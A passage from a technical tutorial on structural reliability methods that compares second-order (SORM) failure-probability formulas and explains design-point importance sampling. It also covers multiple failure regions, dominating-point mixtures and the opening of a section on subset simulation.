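where Re takes the real part. Here are all the formulas on the running example, in units of 10⁻³:

| κ | FORM | Breitung | Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | Tvedt | Numerical integration |
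|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.854 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 2.13 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 4.27 | 11.0 | undefined | 3.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.35 | 13.5 | undefined | undefined | 3.36 |

The Hohenbichler–Rackwitz and Tvedt refinements improve on Breitung's formula when the curvature is gentle or the boundary bends away from the origin. At β = 1 and κ = 0.2, the errors are −5% for Breitung, +2% for Hohenbichler–Rackwitz and +0.7% for Tvedt. But both refinements break down at smaller curvatures than Breitung's formula does. At β = 3, Breitung's formula requires κ below 0.333, Hohenbichler–Rackwitz requires κ below 0.305, and Tvedt's requires κ below 0.25.

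Tvedt's formula can also fail without a singularity. Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, tested several formulas on paraboloids with equal curvature in every direction. For β = 2 and a surface that bends away from the origin with a curvature radius of 10, they found that Tvedt's formula gives no usable probability above 30 inputs. With 31 inputs, the result is slightly negative.

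Their own proposal replaces the separate curvatures with their average. The exact expression then reduces to a one-dimensional integral, which has no singularity at βκ = 1, and they fitted a closed formula to it by trial and error. The average requires only the sum of the curvatures, so the analyst can skip the rotation of axes and the eigenvalue calculation. However, curvatures of opposite sign cancel. With κ₁ = 0.2, κ₂ = −0.2 and β = 3, the average is zero and the method returns the FORM value, while Breitung's formula gives a probability 25% higher.

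### How large the errors get in published tests

A good test case is the sum of n independent exponential inputs with mean 1, where failure means that the sum exceeds a threshold. The exact probability is known, and the boundary bends towards the origin in standard normal space. Zhao and Ono took the case from Hohenbichler and Rackwitz and chose the thresholds to keep the exact probability at 0.010. Converted from reliability indices to probabilities, the results are:

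| Inputs | FORM | Breitung | Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | Zhao–Ono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.00060 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.00010 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.010 |

Zhao and Ono label their second-order comparison "Breitung's", but its values match the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula. The Breitung column here comes from applying Breitung's original formula to their β and curvature radius.

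With twenty inputs, FORM is too low by a factor of almost a hundred, and the two classical SORM formulas are too high by factors of four and seven. No single curvature is large, since the radius is about 8, but each input after the first adds another factor to the product. Zhao and Ono's formula, which approximates the probability beyond a paraboloid, is nearly right, so the paraboloid describes this boundary well and most of the SORM error comes from the two classical formulas.

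Analysts can avoid that part of the error by evaluating the exact expression numerically, which requires no further model runs once they have the curvatures. Zhao and Ono do this with an inverse Fourier transform, which also handles general quadratic boundaries. For one paraboloid with eight inputs and β = 2, the transform gives a failure probability of 1.29 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.24 × 10⁻³ from half a million random samples. Zhao and Ono's fitted formula gives 1.00 × 10⁻³.

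Many engineering problems are much milder. In Du's example of a cantilever beam under two lognormal forces, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.0531, SORM 0.0538 and a million Monte Carlo runs 0.0541. The sampling error of the last figure is about 0.0002, so FORM really is about 2% low. Du also analyses a wooden beam with an aluminium plate and twenty random inputs:

| Method | Failure probability | Runs of the model |
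|---|---|---|
| FORM | 8.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 88 |
| SORM | 8.78 × 10⁻⁴ | 550 |
| Monte Carlo | 8.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000,000 |

Du concludes that SORM is more accurate than FORM here, but the Monte Carlo estimate is too imprecise to show which is more accurate. A million runs at this probability produce fewer than 900 failures, which leaves a standard error of 3.4%, and the FORM estimate is only 2% below the Monte Carlo one. SORM took six times as many runs as FORM and changed the estimate by 1%.

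### The cost of curvature

Those extra runs are used to compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g. With n inputs it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 210 for Du's beam and 77,028 for the truss with 392 inputs that Haukaas analysed. An adjoint program greatly reduces the work, because the change in the gradient after a small step along one input gives a whole column of the matrix. The truss would need about 392 further gradients.

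Often an analyst needs only the few largest curvatures, because a curvature near zero contributes a factor near 1 to the SORM estimate. Der Kiureghian and De Stefano (1991), in *Efficient Algorithm for Second-Order Reliability Analysis*, use only gradients to find the curvatures one at a time, starting with the largest in absolute value, and stop when the latest one is negligible. They demonstrate this on a finite-element problem with 99 random inputs.

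The design-point search can also be used to estimate curvature without computing second derivatives. In the running example, each HL-RF step multiplied the sideways error by about βκ. The last two values of u₂ were 0.214 and 0.128, a ratio of 0.598, and dividing this by β = 3 gives κ ≈ 0.199. In more dimensions, the curvature with the largest absolute value mostly determines this ratio in the last steps of the search.

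Both approaches are curvature-fitting methods, which match the paraboloid to the boundary's curvature at the design point. Point-fitting methods instead pass a quadratic surface through several points a short distance away. Zhao and Ono's version evaluates g at a central point and at two points along each axis, which takes 2n + 1 runs. It fits a quadratic without cross terms, finds the design point of that quadratic, and repeats the procedure there, usually three to six times. On a problem with one normal and one lognormal input, it converged after four rounds to a failure probability of 4.01 × 10⁻³. The exact value is 4.02 × 10⁻³, and FORM gives 5.36 × 10⁻³.

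Point-fitting is especially useful when the simulator's output is slightly rough. Zhao and Ono added the ripple 0.001·sin(1000x) for each of six inputs to a linear limit-state function. The ripple changes the function by at most 0.006, but its second derivatives reach 1,000, so the curvature at a single point would be meaningless. Their fitted reliability index moved from 2.2732 to 2.2734. The user has to choose the spacing between points, and Zhao and Ono recommend 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

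### Which input drives the failure

The components of α are called direction cosines, and engineers often value them as much as the probability. They follow directly from the design point, as αᵢ = uᵢ*/β, and their squares add up to 1. Papaioannou and Straub (2021), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors*, show that αᵢ² is the share of input i in the variance of the linearised g. For the strength-and-load example, the shares are 41% for the strength and 59% for the load. In Du's wooden beam, the allowable stress of the material accounts for 96%, the six forces together for about 3%, and the eleven lengths and cross-section dimensions for almost nothing. For someone who wants a safer beam, looking into the strength of the material is therefore more useful than measuring the beam's width more carefully.

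The cosines also give the effect of design changes on β. Raising the mean of a normal input with standard deviation σᵢ by a small amount δ changes β by −αᵢδ/σᵢ. In the strength-and-load example α₁ is −0.64, so raising the mean strength by 0.1 raises β by 0.64 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.26, from 3.84 to 4.10. Raising a normal input's standard deviation by δ lowers β by about βαᵢ²δ/σᵢ.

Papaioannou and Straub also decompose the variance of the failure indicator, a variable equal to 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, an input with αᵢ² = 0.9 accounts for 90% of the variance of g but by itself explains only 31% of the indicator's variance. Including its interactions with the other inputs raises that share to nearly 100%, because even a dominant input seldom causes a rare failure on its own. When the boundary is flat, all three measures rank the inputs in the same order,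 so αᵢ² is still a sound guide to which inputs matter most.

When the boundary is curved, the squared direction cosines can mislead because they miss any input that contributes to failure only through curvature. In the running example α = (1, 0), so the misalignment u₂ has zero importance by this measure. An engineer who therefore fixed u₂ at zero would get a failure probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³ at κ = 0.2 instead of 2.13 × 10⁻³.

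### No error bar

Unlike Monte Carlo, which provides an estimate of its sampling error, FORM and SORM provide no error estimate. Ansys acknowledges this about FORM in its software manual. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) describes both methods as still central to structural and mechanical reliability analysis, but less effective when the boundary is irregular.

A large gap between the FORM and SORM results is a useful warning. A small gap is weak reassurance, because both methods look at the boundary in the same place. Take

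g(u) = 3 − u₁ − 0.01u₂⁴.

The design point is (3, 0) and the curvature there is zero, so FORM and every SORM formula based on that curvature give 1.35 × 10⁻³. The true probability is 1.67 × 10⁻³, nearly a quarter higher, because the boundary bends towards the origin further from the design point. With Breitung's formula, a parabola through the design point and the boundary points at u₂ = ±2 gives 1.55 × 10⁻³, and one through the design point and the boundary points at u₂ = ±3 gives 1.99 × 10⁻³. An analyst can detect the problem from the difference between these two estimates, but only by running the model away from the design point.

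## How does importance sampling around the design point work?

Grooteman (2011) notes in *An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural reliability* that importance sampling can supply the error estimate that FORM and SORM lack, but it requires further model runs. The method draws random inputs from a distribution that produces many failures, then weights each failure to correct for the change of distribution. When that distribution is centred on the design point, about 600 runs can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a few million.

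### Weighted failures

Let I(u) be 1 if the system fails at u and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of I under the standard normal density φₙ. Multiplying and dividing by any other density h gives

P = ∫ I(u) φₙ(u) du = ∫ I(u) w(u) h(u) du, with w(u) = φₙ(u)/h(u).

The last integral is the average of I·w when u is drawn from the proposal density h. To estimate it, we draw N points from h, run the model at each, add up the weights of the failures and divide by N. If h produces some kind of failure a hundred times as often as the original density does, each such failure has weight 1/100.

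The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals P on average, provided h is positive wherever failures can occur. Song rejects an early proposal density, published by Shinozuka in 1983, because it is zero at some failure points. The sample can never include those points, so the estimate stays too low no matter how many runs are made.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · [∫ I(u) φₙ(u)²/h(u) du − P²].

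The integral in the brackets is the second moment, the average of (I·w)² under h. In practice, the analyst approximates the estimate's coefficient of variation from the sample by dividing the standard deviation of the N values of I·w, zeros included, by √N times their mean.

Importance sampling has zero variance when the proposal is the input density restricted to failures, h*(u) = I(u)φₙ(u)/P. Every draw is then a failure with weight P, so a single draw gives the exact answer, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves. We can't use this density directly, because writing it down requires P and the whole failure region. It is still a good target, and Renganathan and Booth approximate it with a statistical model that they refine as the runs come in. They warn that a badly chosen proposal can give a larger variance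 than plain Monte Carlo.

### Moving the centre to the design point

Most failures lie just behind the boundary near u*, so a simple approximation to the ideal density is the standard normal density moved from the origin to u*. Its weight is

w(u) = exp(−½‖u‖² + ½‖u − u*‖²) = exp(−u*·u + β²/2).

Only the component of u along u* affects the weight. For β = 3, a failure at the design point has weight 0.0111, and a failure one unit further out in that direction has weight 0.00055.

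If the boundary is flat, half the draws are failures, and the variance has an exact formula. Write v for the component of u along u*, so that failure means v ≥ β. Since one factor of w turns h back into φₙ, the second moment is the integral of φ(v)·exp(−βv + β²/2) over v ≥ β. Completing the square turns the integrand into e^(β²)·φ(v + β), and the integral is

e^(β²) Φ(−2β).

Dividing the second moment of a single draw by P² = Φ(−β)² and subtracting 1 gives the draw's squared coefficient of variation, which is 3.39 at β = 3. A 10% relative standard error therefore requires 3.39/0.1², or about 340, draws.

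| β | Failure probability | Draws around u* for a 10% error | Plain Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 230 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 340 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 450 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 570 | 350 million |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Finding u* takes additional model runs, typically a few dozen to a few hundred without adjoint gradients. If the failure boundary is flat, the number of inputs doesn't affect the number of draws needed, because the components parallel to the boundary affect neither the weight nor the failure condition.

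The number of draws still rises slowly with β, and for large β it is close to 125β. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that the number also grows in proportion to β for curved boundaries, under conditions on the curvature and on where the other failures lie. They attribute this growth to the proposal scattering its draws over about one unit on either side of the boundary, while the weight falls by a factor of e with every 1/β of depth. Only the draws in a layer about 1/β thick contribute much to the estimate, and this layer gets thinner as failure gets rarer.

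Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)* credits the method to Bourgund and Bucher, who published it in 1986. The proposal it describes keeps the distribution types, variances and correlations of the original inputs and moves only their mean to the design point. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Procedure Using the Design Points (ISPUD)*, which documents a newer tool, instead keeps the covariance in standard normal space. The two proposals are the same for normal inputs and can differ for others, but either gives an unbiased estimate when the weights match the proposal. The newer tool can draw a fixed number of samples or continue until the estimated coefficient of variation falls below a target. The method remains a standard choice. For example, the benchmark in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) uses a standard normal proposal centred on the point that FORM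 finds.

For Du's wooden beam, about 3,000 draws around the design point would match the precision of the million Monte Carlo runs, if the boundary is as flat as the close agreement between FORM and SORM suggests. Deciding between the FORM and SORM estimates would take about 140,000 draws, enough to reduce the error to half the gap between them.

### What a curved boundary does to the variance

Curvature doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights are exact and the model itself decides which draws are failures. It does change the variance, and a short calculation shows how. For any failure region, the second moment equals

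e^(β²) × the probability that a standard normal cloud centred at −u* lands in the failure region.

The variance depends on the failure region's probability under a standard normal density shifted to −u*, the mirror image of the design point. A flat boundary is 2β from −u*, so this probability is Φ(−2β). If the boundary bends towards the origin, parts of it away from the design point can be nearer to −u* than the design point is.

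In the running example, with β = 3, numerical integration gives:

| κ | Failure probability | Draws around u* for a 10% error | Plain Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.82 × 10⁻³ | 480 | 122,000 |
| 0 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 340 | 74,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 × 10⁻³ | 370 | 61,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.13 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 × 10⁻³ | 9,100 | 33,000 |

At κ = 0.3 most of the saving is gone. More than half of the second moment comes from failures with u₂ beyond 4 in either direction, which the proposal produces about once in 16,000 draws. The boundary point (0.6, 4) has weight 14.9, over a thousand times the weight at the design point. One such draw in a run of a thousand would raise the estimate by five times the true probability. Most runs of that length contain no failures this far out, so they tend to underestimate the probability. The error calculated from them is also too small,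 because the sample contains no large weights.

The variance result of Li and colleagues requires βκᵢ < ½ for every principal curvature κᵢ, which is stricter than the condition βκᵢ < 1 that makes u* a nearest point. In the running example the limit is κ = 1/6, and the table shows the required computation rising soon after κ passes this value. The result also requires u* to be the failure point nearest to −u*, which is hard to verify when there are many inputs.

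### Using SORM to sample better

An analyst who has already computed the curvatures can use them to reduce the variance. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, whose 1988 refinement of Breitung's formula appeared in the previous section, also used importance sampling to correct second-order estimates. A simple version of the idea works as follows. At each sideways position w, let b(w) be the value of v at which failure begins. If each line parallel to u* crosses the boundary only once, P is the average of Φ(−b(w)) over standard normal w. Now draw each wᵢ from the wider or narrower normal distribution that the curvature implies, with variance 1/(1 − κᵢψ), where ψ = φ(β)/Φ(−β). The weights then combine into

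P = P_SORM × the average of [Φ(−b(w))/Φ(−β)] · exp(−½ψ Σκᵢwᵢ²),

where P_SORM is the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz estimate. If that estimate is good, the quantity being averaged is close to 1 for most draws, and a small sample is enough.

For κ = 0.2 in the running example, the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz estimate is 2.30 × 10⁻³ and the average correction is 0.92, which gives the correct 2.13 × 10⁻³. Three draws give a standard error of 10%. Reaching 1% takes 300 draws, compared with about 100,000 for the plain design-point proposal. Each draw takes several model runs to search along a line for the boundary, but the total number of runs is still much lower.

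Li and colleagues propose two other repairs. The first keeps the design-point proposal and adds a control variate, a second quantity that has a known mean and is computed from the same draws. Here, that quantity is the corresponding estimate for the SORM paraboloid. Its sampling error is nearly the same as the main estimate's, so subtracting that error removes most of the error in the main estimate, and the required number of draws stops growing with β. The proof covers a version that discards extremely distant draws, because the control variate otherwise has infinite variance.

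The second repair changes the proposal. It draws the sideways position with variance 1/(1 − βκᵢ), then draws a depth behind the paraboloid from an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, which is roughly how failures are distributed there. A small share of the draws goes in front of the paraboloid, because the true failure region may extend beyond it and leaving those draws out would bias the estimate. With this proposal, the coefficient of variation near the design point shrinks as the failure becomes rarer. Li and colleagues tested both repairs on a randomly driven system with 4,000 inputs, using 100,000 simulated paths for each of several noise levels, and estimated probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. Combining the two repairs gave the smallest errors, though Li and colleagues have no proof for the combination.

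These methods use sampling to correct the initial estimates from FORM and SORM. *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) argues for this combination over purely numerical estimates because the design points, unlike a probability alone, help explain the causes of failure.

### Sampling outside the sphere

Harbitz (1986), in *An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation*, used only the distance β, not the direction of u*. No failure lies closer to the origin than β, so any run inside the sphere of that radius is wasted. The proposal is therefore the standard normal density restricted to the outside of the sphere. Every failure has the same weight c, the probability that a standard normal vector lies outside the sphere, and the estimate is c times the fraction of draws that fail.

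Song explains how to draw from this density. Scaling a standard normal vector to length 1 gives the direction. The squared radius comes from a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, restricted to values above β², and c is the probability of that range before the restriction. The draws cover every direction, so the method can't miss a second failure region on the far side of the origin. If the search returns too small a value for β, the sampling is only less efficient, but if the value is too large, the sampling misses failures inside the sphere.

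The saving disappears quickly as inputs are added, because the squared distance of a random point from the origin averages n. For β = 3 and a failure probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³:

| Inputs | Probability outside the sphere | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 720 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 39,000 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 73,000 |

With twenty inputs the sphere saves less than 2% of the Monte Carlo runs.

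The method needs the radius in advance, and many draws outside the sphere are still safe. Later versions address these weaknesses. Grooteman's earlier adaptive method finds the radius during sampling, so it needs no separate search for the design point. It was reliable but inefficient, because most draws still missed the failure region.

The 2011 successor therefore samples directions instead of points. Along each random direction, it searches for the distance r at which failure begins and adds the probability that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom exceeds r², where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs this probability is exp(−r²/2), so a direction that meets the boundary at r = 3 contributes 0.011. Grooteman's method runs the real model only for directions in which the boundary seems to lie within a sphere whose radius is slightly larger than the smallest distance found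 so far. It uses a fitted formula for the rest. The method suits problems with up to about 40 inputs. It overestimates the probability if there is a safe area behind the failure region, because it counts everything beyond the first crossing as failure.

*AK-ARBIS* (2020) combines the adaptive sphere with a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of g. Points inside the sphere need no evaluation, which leaves fewer candidates for training the surrogate. Hong, Song and colleagues, in *A stratified beta-sphere sampling method combined with important sampling and active learning*, use several spheres to divide the space into shells. The chi-square distribution gives the exact probability of each shell, so an analyst only has to estimate the fraction of failures within each shell and can use more runs in the shells that matter.

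### The 1993 benchmark

By the early 1990s there were enough competing proposals to need a systematic comparison, and *A benchmark study on importance sampling techniques in structural reliability* (Engelund and Rackwitz, 1993) provided one. Song's course notes draw on that study to test a later method using four criteria: the number of inputs, the failure probability, the curvature of the boundary and numerical noise in g.

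Each criterion needs its own kind of test problem. The first two tests use a plane as the boundary and vary either the number of inputs or β while holding the other fixed. Sphere exclusion does badly on the first test, while the design-point proposal does well on both. The curvature test uses a paraboloid in five inputs and adjusts β along with the curvature to keep the failure probability near 1.3 × 10⁻³, since a change in computational effort could otherwise reflect a change in the probability. The noise test adds a small ripple, 0.001·sin(100x) for each input, to a curved limit-state function.

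Song tests a method, published by Kurtz and Song in 2013, that does not search for a design point. It fits a mixture of normal densities to the failures found in a preliminary sample and uses the mixture as the proposal density. On the three curvature problems, it took between 4,600 and 7,000 runs in total, compared with about 300,000 for plain Monte Carlo, and the two methods' estimates of the failure probability differed by less than 4%.

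The noise test also shows that an estimate can be far too low and still have a small reported error. Its failure region has two design points. A single normal density, fitted in the same way, gave a failure probability of 1.09 × 10⁻³ with a reported coefficient of variation of 3%, whereas plain Monte Carlo gave 3.07 × 10⁻³ and the mixture gave 3.05 × 10⁻³. The estimate was formally unbiased because the single density was positive everywhere, but that density produced failures near the second design point so rarely that none appeared in 2,900 runs. The reported 3% measured only the scatter among the failures in the sample. A proposal centred on one design point has the same weakness, which is why Ansys' newer tool adds a density for each known failure region and, when the user supplies the centres, some extra sampling around the median.

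## What happens when there are several ways to fail?

A failure region can have several nearest points or consist of separate parts, and a search that stops at the first point it finds then misses some of the failures. In the running example at κ = 0.5, the most likely failures combine a moderate load with a moderate misalignment in either direction, at (2, 2) or (2, −2) with β = 2.83. A search from the mean stops at (3, 0) instead.

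| Method | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| FORM at the false point (3, 0) | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| FORM, summed over both design points | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| SORM, summed over both design points | 6.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Numerical integration | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |

FORM's estimate at the false point, (3, 0), is too low by a factor of five. Applying SORM there would have revealed the mistake, because βκ is 1.5 and Breitung's formula then requires the square root of a negative number. At each true design point, the boundary's curvature is 0.177, so βκ is 0.5 and the correction factor is 1.41.

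Importance sampling is even more sensitive to the choice of points:

| Proposal centred on | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 160,000 |
| (2, 2) only | 90 million |
| (2, 2) and (2, −2), half the draws each | 380 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 15,000 |

The worst choice is to centre the sampling density on only one of the true design points. If that point is (2, 2), a failure there has weight 0.018, but one at (2, −2) has weight 54.6. Most samples of a thousand draws contain no failures near (2, −2), so their estimates are far too low.

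### A small reported error and a wrong answer

Let u₁ describe the pressure in a tank that bursts at u₁ ≥ 3.5 and buckles at u₁ ≤ −3. One possible limit-state function is

g = min(3.5 − u₁, 2(u₁ + 3)).

At the mean, the first term is 3.5 and the second is 6, so a search that starts there follows the first term and reaches the design point at distance 3.5 in one step. The engineer centres the proposal on that point and draws 10,000 samples. The estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, with a reported error of 2%. The true probability is 1.6 × 10⁻³, nearly seven times higher, because the estimate misses buckling, which is the more likely failure.

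The usual diagnostics all look healthy, even though the draws include no failures below −3. Half the draws are failures, and none of them has a weight above 0.0022, so no single draw dominates the estimate. A second run with new random numbers agrees with the first, and quadrupling the number of draws halves the reported error. These checks miss the problem because they only compare the draws with one another, and a draw from this proposal lands below −3 about once in 25 billion attempts.

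Such a draw would have a weight of at least 17 million. If it turned up among the 10,000, the estimated probability would be about 1,700 or more. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, impossibly large values offset its usual underestimates. Its true coefficient of variation is about 2,400 rather than 0.02. Reducing the error to 10% would take almost six trillion draws, compared with 63,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

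A simple precaution is to take a tenth of the draws from the original input distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and with 10,000 draws in total there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 1,000 original-distribution draws lands in the buckling region. One such draw would raise the estimate to about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the reported error to about 80%, which is too large to overlook. This works here because buckling is not extremely rare. If the tank buckled only below −5, almost certainly none of those 1,000 draws would land in the buckling region.

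### Counterexamples and dominating points

In the 1990s, the standard recipe for importance sampling from large-deviation theory was to shift the distribution towards the most likely way for the rare event to happen. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples where this recipe does worse than naive sampling. In all of them, the event can happen in more than one way. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator as the event gets rarer, and in others it grows or is infinite.

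One of them averages m independent terms, each a normal variable (mean 1.5, variance 1) minus an exponential variable (mean 1). The rare event is an average above 1.5 or below −1.5. Since the expected average is 0.5, the upper side is much more likely, and the recipe shifts the distribution there. The second moment of the estimator then grows without limit as m increases, even though the probability goes to zero. As in the tank example, this happens because a draw very occasionally lands on the lower side with an enormous weight.

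The usual cure is to sample around a whole set of points, called dominating points. In standard normal space, boundary points a₁, …, aᵣ form a dominating set if every failure u satisfies

aᵢ·(u − aᵢ) ≥ 0 for at least one i,

and if the set has no superfluous points. Geometrically, each aᵢ defines the half-space that begins at aᵢ and extends directly away from the origin, and together these half-spaces cover the failure region. For the tank, the dominating points are 3.5 and −3.

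The proposal is a mixture with one normal density around each point:

h(u) = α₁φₙ(u − a₁) + … + αᵣφₙ(u − aᵣ), where the shares αᵢ add up to 1.

If a failure lies in the half-space of aᵢ, its weight is at most

(1/αᵢ) · exp(−aᵢ·u + ‖aᵢ‖²/2) ≤ (1/αᵢ) · exp(−‖aᵢ‖²/2).

The first expression keeps only one component of the mixture in the denominator, and the inequality follows from aᵢ·u ≥ ‖aᵢ‖². So no failure can have an enormous weight, and because the second moment is at most the largest possible weight times P, this also limits the variance. With equal shares, estimating the tank's failure probability with a 10% error takes about 560 draws. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, use mixtures of this kind to restore efficiency in problems like Glasserman and Wang's.

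Each weight must use the density of the whole mixture, even though each draw comes from only one component. If the engineer used only that component's density, a draw from the component at 3.5 that reached −3 would again have a weight in the tens of millions.

The two design points at κ = 0.5 are not quite a dominating set. Their half-spaces cover only the points with u₁ + |u₂| ≥ 4, so they miss the failure point (3, 0). This does little harm, because the weight at (3, 0) under the mixture is 0.135, less than four times the weight at the design points.

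### Can the minor points be left out?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that this remedy is often more than is needed. They prove that if one dominating point is strictly the nearest, a proposal centred on it alone gives an estimate that is close to the truth with high probability as the event gets rarer. The variance may be very large, but it comes from draws that almost never occur, and the missed regions' share of the probability shrinks exponentially. When they reran the sum example with 10,000 samples, the one-sided estimator did about as well as the two-sided one.

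They wanted this result because finding every dominating point can be impractical. For a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, they estimated the probability that random noise on the 784 pixels changes the answer. They found the first 100 dominating points in a week of computing, and there may be many more. Estimates based on anything from 1 to 41 points were nearly the same. The half-space of the nearest point contains only about 80% of the failure probability, but roughly 90 in every 10,000 draws from a proposal centred at that point are failures outside the half-space. Using fewer points affected the error bars more than the estimates. At three of the four noise levels, nominal 95% intervals from the nearest point alone contained the true value only about 88% of the time.

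The theorem is less useful when two points are almost equally near. Bai and colleagues give the example of a normal variable that fails above 4 or below −4.04. A thousand draws around 4 will almost certainly miss the lower region, so the estimate comes out 46% too low. In another test, a random walk of ten steps fails if it strays too far in either direction. With 10,000 draws around one of the two equally near points, they estimated a failure probability of (3.18 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁴, while a mixture over all the points gave (6.15 ± 0.47) × 10⁻⁴. They consider an error of this size arguably acceptable for a rare event because the order of magnitude is right. That accuracy may be enough to rank designs, but not to show that a design meets a prescribed limit.

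The theorem also doesn't cover the tank, where the search found the farther of the two points. To apply the theorem, an analyst has to know that the point found is the nearest one, which a local search can't establish. Taking more draws doesn't help either, because the result holds only for moderate sample sizes. In very large samples, the draws with enormous weights begin to appear.

Missed regions have little effect on the variance if they are at least 2β from −u*, the mirror image of the design point. For a design point at 3.5, this includes any failures below −10.5.

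### Searching for the remaining points

The simplest way to find further design points is to repeat the search from random starting points. This works at κ = 0.5. The false point at (3, 0) has βκ = 1.5, so an HL-RF search that starts slightly to one side moves away from it. A search from (0, 1) gives successive u₂ values of 1.30, 1.56, 1.75 and 1.87, converging to 2. Starts with positive u₂ lead to (2, 2) and starts with negative u₂ lead to (2, −2), so the probability that ten random starts miss one of them is 1 in 512.

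Searches are more likely to miss a failure region if few starting points lead to it. If 1% of them do, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 searches will all miss it, and the analyst doesn't know in advance what share of starting points lead there.

In 1998, Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed a more systematic method. Once a search has found a design point uᵢ*, they add a bulge to g around it,

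B(u) = s · (r² − ‖u − uᵢ*‖²)² within distance r of uᵢ*, and zero elsewhere,

and search again. The bulge raises g near the known point, which moves the boundary away from the origin there, so the new search tends to go somewhere else. They set the radius to r = 1.1βᵢ, just large enough to include the origin, so that the bulge already influences the first step. The height is

s = 0.75βᵢ‖∇g(uᵢ*)‖ / [(1.1βᵢ)² − (0.75βᵢ)²]².

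Suppose the search at κ = 0.5 has found (2, 2). Then r = 3.11 and s = 0.112. Adding the bulge changes the gradient at the origin from (−1, 0) to (0.50, 1.50). The first HL-RF step leads to (−0.66, −1.98), which is outside the bulge, and the second leads to (2.01, −1.99), almost exactly the other design point.

The analyst then adds a second bulge and searches again. Eventually the searches find only spurious points created by the bulges, or points too far from the origin to matter. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, call the method efficient at locating several regions but note that it needs gradients. Neither bulges nor restarts can prove that every design point has been found. That requires an exhaustive search with a certificate, which a later section discusses.

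### Combining the points

Engineers treat a list of design points as a series system, which fails if any one of its parts does, like a chain with several links. Each point contributes a half-space with probability Φ(−βᵢ), but simply adding these counts any overlap twice. For two points the corrected sum is

P ≈ Φ(−β₁) + Φ(−β₂) − Φ₂(−β₁, −β₂; ρ), with ρ = α₁·α₂,

where α₁ and α₂ here are the unit vectors pointing to the two design points, and Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ.

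At κ = 0.5 the two directions are perpendicular, so ρ = 0 and the overlap is only 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The overlap matters when the points are close together. For two points at distance 3 with ρ = 0.9 (directions 26 degrees apart), correcting for the overlap lowers the sum from 2.7 × 10⁻³ to 2.1 × 10⁻³.

Neither sum accounts for curvature or for design points the search has missed. Sampling from a mixture corrects for the curvature. Au, Papadimitriou and Beck combine the two approaches in *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points*. They use an asymptotic formula for a quick first estimate, then importance sampling with information from all the design points, which converges much faster than sampling based on one.

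### Breitung's case against subset simulation

Many engineers avoid the search for design points altogether by using subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

The failure probability P can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, P = P(g < c₁) · P(g < c₂ | g < c₁) · … · P(g < 0 | g < cₘ), where the thresholds satisfy c₁ > c₂ > … > cₘ > 0.

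The algorithm draws a first sample from the input distribution and sets c₁ so that g < c₁ for, typically, a tenth of the sample. From these points it starts Markov chains, random walks that generate more points with g < c₁. It sets c₂ in the same way and continues until it reaches failure. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six levels, each with a moderate sample. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) recommends the method for general reliability problems because it needs only a model that turns inputs into outputs.

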